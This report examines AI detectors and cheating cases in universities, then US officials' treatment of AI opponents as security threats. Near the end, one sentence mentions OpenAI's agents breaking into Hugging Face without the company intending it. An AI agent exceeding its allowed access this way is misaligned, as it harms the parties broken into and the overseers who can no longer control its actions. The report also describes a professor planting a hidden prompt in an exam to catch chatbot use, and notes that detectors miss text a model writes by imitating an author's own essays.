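As AI spread, software companies began offering tools to detect its use. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023, and GPTZero and Pangram sell rival products. Proctoring firms, which watch candidates through webcams and record their screens, have spread less than one might expect. Phil Newton of Swansea University asked every British university about its exams in 2024, and reported for the think tank Policy Exchange in August 2026 that 78 per cent set remote online exams but only 10 per cent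 had online proctoring.

Detection firms profit from suspicion, unlike the motoring organisations that helped police the seaside in the 1960s, though the firms also compete on how rarely they accuse the innocent. Some universities have rejected their products. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023. Lecturers evidently become suspicious without software too. The University of Galway told its student newspaper that it does not approve the use of detection tools, but it still had 298 suspected AI cases (Donovan, 2026, *298 suspected AI cheating cases at University of Galway*).

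Punishment has increased most clearly at the Russell Group, 24 large British research universities. They penalised more than 2,000 undergraduates for misusing AI in 2024-25, up from around 700 the year before, according to DESIblitz. University College London, Imperial College London, Glasgow and Leeds all expelled students that year. The universities punished more students, but not necessarily more harshly for the same offence. Expulsion was already a penalty and remains rare, and London South Bank expelled nobody over AI.

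Innovation, Cohen's term for officials setting aside their usual limits, is the most troubling of the three. A plagiarism checker shows the panel the passage a student copied, whereas an AI detector gives a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that nobody can check that score against the evidence, because the detector cites none. A student who did nothing wrong therefore has little basis for a defense.

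Some students have to prove their innocence. In 2023 Moira Olmsted, an autistic student in Missouri, received a zero after a detector flagged her work. According to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*, she got the grade changed but was warned that her teacher would treat another flag as plagiarism, and she began recording her screen while she wrote. In 2025 the broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University had asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the procedures of all 140 British universities and found growing reliance on declarations, oral questioning and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect.

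Logs of the writing process can provide better evidence. Grammarly Authorship, released in 2024, records which passages a student typed and which they pasted, and can replay the work. At Hingham High School in Massachusetts, the revision history showed that a boy had spent 52 minutes on a history project that took his classmates seven to nine hours. His notes also cited books that do not exist. His parents sued over his detention and low grade, but in November 2024 a federal judge declined to order the school to change the grade.

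Traps are another new method. A professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi embedded a prompt in a midterm exam and caught 32 students, according to *Alcorn State University Professor Catches 32 Students Using AI Chatbots On Midterm* (Michelle, 2026). If the planted instruction is too strange to follow by accident, an answer that follows it is stronger evidence than an AI detector's score, but the method depends on lecturers deceiving their own classes.

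### How a detector works

Many early detectors measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

The perplexity would be 10 if every word had a 1 in 10 chance, and 50 if every word had a 1 in 50 chance. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so the detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some products also measure how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. Others, including Pangram, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

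Schnell explains in *Who Wrote This?* (2026) that a result of "98% AI" might be a raw model score or the fraction of sentences that look artificial, rather than the chance that the student cheated. He also shows that no detector can be perfect if some texts could have been written by either a human or an AI. Suppose that human and AI essays are equally common and that their probability distributions overlap by 10 per cent. Even an ideal detector would then misclassify about 5 per cent of essays, half the overlap.

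The meaning of "AI-written" is also unclear. It could describe the work of a student who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, or of one who rewrites every sentence of a chatbot's draft. A detector's result doesn't show which of these the course allowed. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects to treating AI use as either permitted or cheating, because people writing in a second language may be using it to learn.

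### Tests of accuracy since 2023

In the best-known test, which is now out of date, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language exam (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent of essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The average fell to 12 per cent when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the exam essays. Plain vocabulary lowers perplexity, which the detectors treat as a sign of AI writing, so help from AI made the essays look more human.

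The best commercial detectors have since improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found that three of them far outperformed an open-source detector, which misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text in some genres. The commercial detectors were still less accurate on passages under 50 words.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of AI detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages written by people before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. The writers were established bloggers, short-story writers and scientists, so the results are weaker evidence of how often the detectors wrongly flag first-year students' work.

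*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used a more relevant sample of about 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8 per cent of those who applied before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram did so for 0.3 per cent. The researchers found no higher rate for international applicants. The bias that Liang and colleagues reported therefore does not seem to affect these two products in this setting.

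In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the detector. Whether a student's work is flagged can therefore depend more on which detector the university uses than on anything the student did.

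There is less independent evidence about Turnitin, which declined to let Bloomberg test its detector. Pangram, a competitor, reports in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* that Turnitin's stated rate of false flags on academic writing is 0.51 per cent, and claims a rate of 0.004 per cent for itself.

Detectors are also more likely to miss cheats who take some trouble. The three detectors Epoch AI tested caught nearly all text from a simple prompt, but missed between 10 and 18 per cent when the model had five samples of an author's writing to imitate. For scientific writing, they missed about a quarter or more. A student could give a model their own old essays to imitate in the same way.

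### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose that students submit 10,000 essays and that AI wrote 1,000 of them. A detector catches 90 per cent of these, or 900, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,000, or 450. If the university accuses everyone whose essay is flagged, the innocent share of the accused is

450 ÷ (900 + 450) = 1/3.

With a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, the university would accuse 90 innocent students, and their share would be

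90 ÷ (900 + 90) = about 9 per cent.

At a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, 27 innocent students would be accused, about 3 per cent of all those accused. A detector with a stated reliability of 95 per cent can therefore be unfit for use in discipline, while one whose stated reliability is only slightly higher may be useful as a first step.

The rarer cheating is, the larger the share of accused students who are innocent. If AI had written half of the 10,000 essays, the first detector would flag 4,500 guilty students and 250 innocent ones, so about 5 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. If AI had written just 100, it would flag 90 guilty students and 495 innocent ones, so about 85 per cent would be innocent.

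The risk of a false flag also grows with each essay a student submits. At a rate of 1 per cent per essay, a student who submits 20 during a degree has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's plain style once is likely to do so again. The false flags would then fall repeatedly on a few students, and a panel might mistake the repetition for proof of cheating.

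Hearings can correct some errors. London South Bank dismissed seven of its 21 AI cases in 2024/25. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI, and said it dismissed around a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. A dismissal may only mean that the evidence was weak, so these figures do not show how many of the students were innocent. Even students whose cases are dismissed may have waited months for a mark or a degree.

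Giving up detectors would not end punishment on suspicion, because an admissions reader can still mark down an essay without giving the applicant a hearing. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied did not screen essays for AI, but applicants were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to get in for each AI-written essay they submitted, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other factors. In a separate experiment, the staff gave lower ratings to essays they thought AI had written. GPTZero flagged only about two-thirds of the essays they suspected.

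### The case for enforcement

Honest students have the strongest interest in enforcement. If a classmate can use AI to get the same mark for a few minutes' work, an unenforced ban on AI penalises only the students who obey it. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes students who felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable route to a good grade, and who were frustrated that their universities apparently could not recognise its use. In the 2025 admissions round that Isley and colleagues examined, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they had not used AI.

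Markers can't reliably catch AI-written answers by reading carefully. At the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to online psychology exams for 33 invented students. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of the submissions, and the AI submissions scored on average half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

Other people also rely on a degree to judge what its holder can do. Vince Cable, a former business secretary, wrote in the foreword to Newton's report that AI cheating was eroding the value of degrees. An employer may make a poor hire as a result, but a patient whose nurse cheated in pharmacology has more to lose.

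These are good reasons to punish proven cheating, even if public alarm about it were exaggerated. They do not justify punishing someone on a detector's score alone, since a wrongful finding completely devalues an honest student's degree. If one of the better detectors flags an essay, it is reasonable to ask the student to explain it. A finding of cheating should depend on evidence that the student can see and answer, such as invented references or an inability to discuss the argument.

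### From catching students to redesigning assessment

England's university regulator has shifted much of the responsibility for preventing misuse of AI to universities. On 11 November 2026, the Office for Students published research with the charity Advance HE, and guidance that favours "secure" assessment, such as supervised exams, presentations and oral questioning. Fleming, its director of strategy, said detection software was too unreliable for disciplinary use and that it was better to design assessments so that cheating is impossible, the Financial Times reported. Universities that fail to prevent misuse could face fines.

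Fleming praised the University of Bath for setting some exams in which students cannot use AI and other assessments that assume they will. The University of Sydney adopted a similar "two-lane" system in 2025. Neither university has to police every piece of coursework, because the supervised assessments show what a student can do alone.

Schnell's mathematics gives a reason to expect oral questioning to work better than detection. An examiner can base each question on the student's last answer, and so gather evidence that a fixed essay does not contain. The examiner also learns whether the student understands the subject, which matters more than who wrote the essay.

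There is little direct evidence that redesigning assessment works. In HEPI's survey, 65 per cent of students said assessment had changed significantly because of AI, but that does not show whether the changes worked. The regulator's research relied on interviews and workshops with more than 300 people and did not compare cheating before and after a change. Supervised exams are not completely secure either. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who called a case in New Zealand involving AI glasses "the tip of the iceberg" and doubted that a ban would solve the problem.

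Redesigning assessment is also expensive. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 300 students takes 75 hours of staff time, or 150 if two examiners attend. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, agrees that universities are responsible for standards, but notes that most have little money for redesign and need advice on how to carry it out more than on what to change. Oral exams reward fluent speech, so they may disadvantage the same second-language students whose work the early detectors misclassified. This is a reason to offer several kinds of secure assessment, and Universities UK, which represents the institutions, has asked that they be free to do so.

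### Who has to answer for AI cheating

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Question | Misconduct cases | Detectors and writing logs | Redesigned assessment | Office for Students' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Individual students | All students whose work the university checks | Universities and staff; all students sit the new exams | Universities in England |
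| Before or after harm? | After an alleged offence | During or after writing | Before | Before, with sanctions afterwards |
| Instrument | Lost marks, suspension, expulsion | Scores and records of typing | Supervised exams, oral questioning | Guidance, inspections, possible fines |
| Enforcer | University or school | Lecturers, using companies' software | University | National regulator |
| Ground | Broken norm | Suspicion of a broken norm | Risk that grades no longer measure ability | Same |
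| Binding? | Yes | Depends on the institution | Yes, where adopted | Yes, through the quality rules it explains |

Misconduct cases are a crackdown by the definition used here, even when the student is guilty and the penalty is fair. Redesigned assessment is closer to precaution. The regulator's threat of fines is industry regulation that treats universities as the industry. Wonkhe's *OfS has handed SUs a rulebook for challenging how universities handle AI* (2026) points out that student unions can now use the guidance to hold their universities to account.

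These measures place no duty on the companies that make the chatbots, and some universities are those companies' customers. In HEPI's survey, 38 per cent of students said their institution provided AI tools, most often ChatGPT. A student can therefore face a hearing for misusing a product the university supplied.

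## Treating opponents of AI as a security threat

In 2026, American officials began to treat some people who want less AI as a possible danger to the country. Police analysts wrote about "anti-tech" extremism, the Justice Department warned demonstrators about the law on foreign agents, and President Trump spoke of traitors. A few opponents of AI are accused of serious violence, but far more have signed a petition or told a pollster that they don't want a data centre nearby.

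### Violence, blockades and lawful protest

The violence officials worry about is real. On 6 April 2026, 13 bullets hit the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and investigators reportedly found a note that read "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also describes an attack days later on the home of an AI company's chief executive. Federal prosecutors charged a Texas man, alleging that he used a Molotov cocktail and carried a document advocating violence against AI executives and investors. When the project described the two cases, no court had ruled on the allegations in either, and it cautioned that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

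A threat can disrupt a company even if nobody carries it out. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat it linked to a former associate of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had warned the police and AI companies about the man.

Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence, usually expecting to be arrested. Members of Stop AI have done this by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists* (LaChance, 2026) reports that police arrested students at the Washington office of AI lobbyists in August 2026. The activists said they were worried about the balance of power between "the people and the billionaires". Police can fairly clear a blocked entrance whatever the protesters' cause, but an arrest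 for blocking one is not evidence that the person is dangerous.

Most opposition to AI is peaceful and legal. Activists rallied outside Nasdaq's New York headquarters on 19 November to protest Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Residents go to council meetings to object to data centres, and hundreds of thousands of people have signed open letters and petitions.

### What police analysts wrote about "anti-tech" extremism

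In May 2026, WIRED described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Press accounts presented the reports as a federal warning about a new kind of extremist. For example, Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* says that federal agencies increasingly describe "anti-tech extremism" as a new category of domestic threat.

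The most quoted passage came from New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, whose analysts wrote that AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years, which might fuel large protests that would turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". According to *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows*, a reprint of the WIRED report, the term "anti-tech violent extremism" appeared in no public DHS or FBI guide to domestic extremism. DHS had circulated material on the subject, but this did not amount to a public definition that people could read and challenge.

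The bureau's forecast also has several steps. AI has to cause upheaval, the upheaval has to bring large crowds onto the streets, and the crowds have to turn violent. If each step had an even chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole sequence would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125,

or one in eight. The bureau gave no such figures. Police do have to plan for unlikely events, but a forecast of this kind puts people who attend the protests under suspicion because of what others might do later.

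The same assessment also discusses Ziz LaSota, a radical from the rationalist movement, where many people worry about AI. Authorities have linked LaSota's small circle to several killings, including those of a landlord and a border agent, but the killings were not attacks on AI companies. A label that covers LaSota's followers, the Indianapolis gunman and a crowd worried about unemployment puts together people who have little in common beyond their concern about AI.

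Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* suggests that the threat of terrorism could give an AI-friendly administration a convenient reason to monitor protest. The leaked reports show that agencies were paying attention, but they are weaker evidence of why they were doing so, since analysts would have had to consider the April attacks under any administration.

### Trump's claim about China

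On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Trump wrote of a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He said that only China was happy about it, and told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) collects this and other posts. In one, Trump used the phrase "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" for people who say that AI will destroy the world or that data centres are bad for their neighbourhood. On 19 September he said the government would use existing criminal and civil law to look for "BAD" actors.

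Republicans in Congress had made a more specific accusation in June. Senator Cotton (2026), who chairs the Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that was reportedly trying to manipulate American opinion on data centres. His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology magnate in Shanghai who funds left-wing nonprofits in the United States. Klippenstein reports that Cotton called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster".

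There is some evidence of Chinese activity. A June policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, cites an OpenAI report on a China-linked influence operation (FDD, 2026). The brief compares the operation to one in 2022 in which covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to stir up opposition to rare-earth processing plants. China has an obvious interest in slowing American AI, so a similar campaign against data centres would not be surprising.

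Some of Cotton's other evidence is much weaker. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he pointed to an April panel on the dangers of AI, hosted by Bernie Sanders, where two of the four speakers were Chinese academics. Cotton noted that one of them teaches at Tsinghua University, which has ties to military research. But the panel was public and advertised as being about international cooperation, and inviting a Chinese professor to speak openly is very different from secretly taking orders from Beijing.

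None of this shows that China created the opposition. A covert campaign can add to an existing grievance, and Cotton accepted in his letter that Americans have "valid concerns" about energy costs and strain on natural resources. To support Trump's claim, officials would need evidence that Chinese messages changed people's minds or that Chinese officials directed particular protests. They have published none. Cotton complained that nobody in the alleged network had been charged under the foreign-agent law.

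### The Justice Department's warning on foreign agents

On 16 September the Justice Department issued a press release about two laws, "Liability for Unregistered Foreign Agents". The law firm Wiley explains how the laws differ in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 is mainly a disclosure law. People who engage in political activities in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, which can be a government, party, company or individual, must register with the Department of Justice and disclose the relationship and their activities. The department's *FARA Index and Act* lists a maximum of five years in prison for a wilful violation.

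The other law, Section 951 of the federal criminal code, applies only to agents of foreign governments and officials. They commit a crime if they act without first notifying the Attorney General, and prosecutors generally use the law for conduct that resembles spying.

The department warned citizens and noncitizens that these duties can apply to an agent of a foreign power who carries out any public activity, including "public demonstrations designed to further the propaganda or other goals" of that power. Raw Story's *Trump brands AI skeptics 'traitors' as his DOJ threatens prison* (2026) notes that the release named nobody and did not mention AI, data centres or any specific protest. The department also said it protects the right to express opinions in public.

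The release changes no law, so whether a protester has to register still depends on their relationship with a foreign principal. Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026), which compares law firms' readings, reports that neither foreign money alone nor agreement with a foreigner's views creates a duty to register. What matters is who asked for the activity, who directs it and how it is financed. Three cases show how this works:

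- A woman in Ohio reads a Chinese newspaper article about data centres and organises a march against one. She has no duty to register.
- A Chinese official asks her to organise the march and tells her what the banners should say. She is acting as an agent and would very likely have to register.
- A campaign group in London emails her to suggest that she join an international day of protest against superintelligence. The group could be a foreign principal, and the email could be a request.

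The last case is uncertain because the Act covers anyone who acts at a foreign principal's "request", and the word is hard to define. In a 1982 case about an American group that raised money for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court placed its meaning somewhere between a command and a plea. A general appeal to thousands of supporters would probably not count, but detailed instructions to one organiser might. The organiser cannot tell the difference from the department's release, although movements for a global pause on AI depend on this kind of contact.

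Klippenstein overstates the danger when he writes that anyone who furthers the goals of a foreign power must notify the government, because the passage he quotes from is about agents. He infers from the warning's timing, two days after Trump's first post, that it was aimed at AI's opponents. This is plausible, especially since Cotton had asked for a FARA investigation three months earlier. But members of Congress had also demanded enforcement on other subjects, and the department may have had several protest movements in mind.

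Lawyers found the release odd for other reasons. *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) describes it as unusual. According to Everything-PR, the release used the phrase "suborn sedition", which is not normal FARA vocabulary, and invited the public to send tips to the FBI. In February 2025 the Attorney General had limited criminal cases under both laws to conduct like traditional espionage, which would seem to exclude nearly every demonstrator. That September, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7, directed terrorism task forces towards possible FARA violations by nongovernmental organisations. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to prosecute all related federal crimes "to the maximum extent permissible by law".

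Prosecutors have used such laws in two recent cases. Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia in California, pleaded guilty in May 2026 to acting as an illegal agent of China. According to *Former CA Mayor Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Agent* (2026), another Wiley alert, Chinese officials had directed her, before she took office, to publish propaganda. Her case did not involve AI, but it shows that covert direction happens and that prosecutors can prove it.

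In the other case, an appeals court in August 2026 upheld the convictions of four activists, including three leaders of the Uhuru movement, a Black socialist group, for conspiring to act as agents of Russia. A jury had acquitted the three leaders of being unregistered agents. *US court upholds 'Foreign Agents Registration' law conviction* (2026), an article in The Militant, a socialist newspaper that opposes the prosecution, reports that all four received three years' probation and 300 hours of community service. They had faced up to five years in prison, and FBI agents had raided their homes and offices before dawn. For a small organisation, an investigation can be a severe penalty even if nobody goes to prison.

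### How common concern about AI is

The opinions that Trump attributes to revolutionaries are common. According to Raw Story, a Gallup poll published in May 2026 found that 71 per cent of Americans and 63 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their area. PJ Media, a conservative site, adds in *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026) that 48 per cent were strongly opposed and 7 per cent strongly in favour.

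People may oppose a data centre without fearing AI. Some dislike the noise or higher electricity bills, and many object to any large building near their home. Surveys about AI itself find less agreement, though still plenty of unease. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) puts the share of Americans who worry about AI at 52 per cent.

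Numbers this large make opinion almost useless for finding dangerous people. Gallup's figure corresponds to about 190 million adults. Suppose, generously, that 1,000 of them were planning violence, and that the police had a warning sign that identified 90 per cent of the violent and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 190,000 harmless ones, so the share of dangerous people among those flagged would be

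900 ÷ (900 + 190,000) = about 0.5 per cent.

No real warning sign is nearly that accurate. Investigators do better when they start with conduct, such as a threat, a purchase of weapons or a scouting trip to an executive's house.

### Companies that watch their critics

In September 2026, Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI activists and listed activism as a "global threat". After the April attack on a chief executive's home, any AI company would have good reason to look for threats against its staff, and keeping a file on a man who has threatened an employee is ordinary security. Such a system would go further, and treat political opposition as a risk in itself, if it kept files on everyone who attends a lawful rally.

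Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have pushed for months to have AI designated as critical infrastructure, like dams, hospitals and nuclear plants. The designation would let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. Boguslaw's sources told him that it would mainly increase surveillance of individual critics.

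That prediction deserves some caution, because the sources are unnamed and there are other reasons to want the designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has also supported safety rules for AI companies, argued for it in an August report on the grounds that nearly every other critical sector now relies on AI. Foreign hackers also threaten data centres, and companies need to tell the government about them. A designation could help them do that and still restrict the sharing of information about protesters, for example by requiring evidence of a specific threat.

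### Is a control culture at work?

Much of this resembles Cohen's account of the mods and rockers. Responsibility has spread from local police to fusion centres, the FBI, congressional committees and perhaps company security teams. Suspicion has also spread to more groups. Cotton's letter in June concerned data centres, but a House letter of 21 July, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), asked the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked groups involved in "AI-related advocacy" more generally. That could include organisations that want safety tests for frontier models but do not object to data centres.

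Trump's posts are the clearest example of treating a wide body of opinion as if it were all part of a violent fringe. He did not distinguish people who throw firebombs from people who object to a building, and the word "traitors" casts them as folk devils. The police documents are more careful because they refer to violence, but the New York forecast still treats mass protest as an early stage of extremism.

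The comparison fails in other respects. The magistrates Cohen described sent dozens of teenagers to detention centres, whereas no opponent of AI is known to have been charged as a foreign agent by early December. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criterion of consensus is also not met, because most of society shares at least one of the group's opinions. Officials could easily target a dozen students in a doorway, or a small nonprofit that cannot afford a lawyer, but not 190 million people.

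### The security argument and the civil-liberties objection

The government's best argument is that waiting would be reckless. One person with a bottle of petrol can carry out an attack, and a security service that ignored the documents and threats that often precede attacks would be failing at its job. Foreign governments do run secret influence campaigns, and a disclosure law lets people say whatever they like as long as they reveal whom they work for.

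Civil-liberties groups object mainly to how much discretion the law gives officials. In *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law calls the Act vague and overbroad. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) reports that the Justice Department prosecuted the civil rights activist W. E. B. Du Bois under it in 1951, when he was campaigning against nuclear weapons. The court acquitted him. More recently, an official White House account suggested that the journalist Tim Miller should register as a foreign agent because he had shared a paraphrase of an Iranian news report.

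Hardly anyone defends firebombing a house, and few would object to prosecuting an organiser who secretly took instructions from Beijing. The two sides disagree about measures that affect people with no such evidence against them. Here the objectors have the better case. A warning that mentions demonstrations without explaining what contact with foreigners is allowed will deter few trained agents, who already know they are breaking the law. It is more likely to worry a volunteer with a friend in a foreign campaign group. Nobody has measured how many people have stayed at home because of the warning, but the department could easily reduce the risk by publishing examples of contacts that do not require registration.

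### Different treatment for companies and their critics

Thirteen days after the foreign-agent warning, Trump signed the White House accord with six AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. He had just described people who say that AI will destroy the world as revolutionaries for an evil cause. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were invited to negotiate even though both had made a similar claim by signing the 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction.

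There are practical reasons for the government to treat AI companies differently from opponents of AI. It needs information that only the companies have, and it cannot sign an agreement with a diffuse public movement. It has also been harsh with a company, as when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The students in Washington meant to block the doorway, while OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. Even so, the federal government responded to the break-in by asking for promises about audits, while Trump threatened to use the courts in response to criticism of the technology.

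The answers to the five questions, as of early December 2026, are these.

| Question | Charges over attacks | Arrests at blockades | Foreign-agent warning | Threat assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears it? | Individuals accused of violence | Individual protesters | Activists and nonprofits with foreign contacts | Potentially anyone active against AI |
| Before or after harm? | After | During or after an alleged offence | Before | Before |
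| Instrument | Prosecution, prison | Arrest | Registration, with prison for wilful violations | Intelligence reports, monitoring |
| Enforcer | Prosecutors and criminal courts | Police and courts | Justice Department, FBI | None directly; police and federal agencies use them |
| Ground | Broken norm | Broken norm | Suspected secret foreign influence | Uncertain hazard |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | The laws are; the release adds no duty | No |

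The charges and arrests are crackdowns as defined here, though some may be well deserved. The threat assessments are the kind of precaution Ericson and Zedner described, in which the uncertain hazard is a person. The foreign-agent warning is a mixed case, because FARA works by disclosure, much as California's SB 53 does for AI developers. But unlike FARA, SB 53 has no prison terms and applies to a few large companies that can easily tell whether it covers them.
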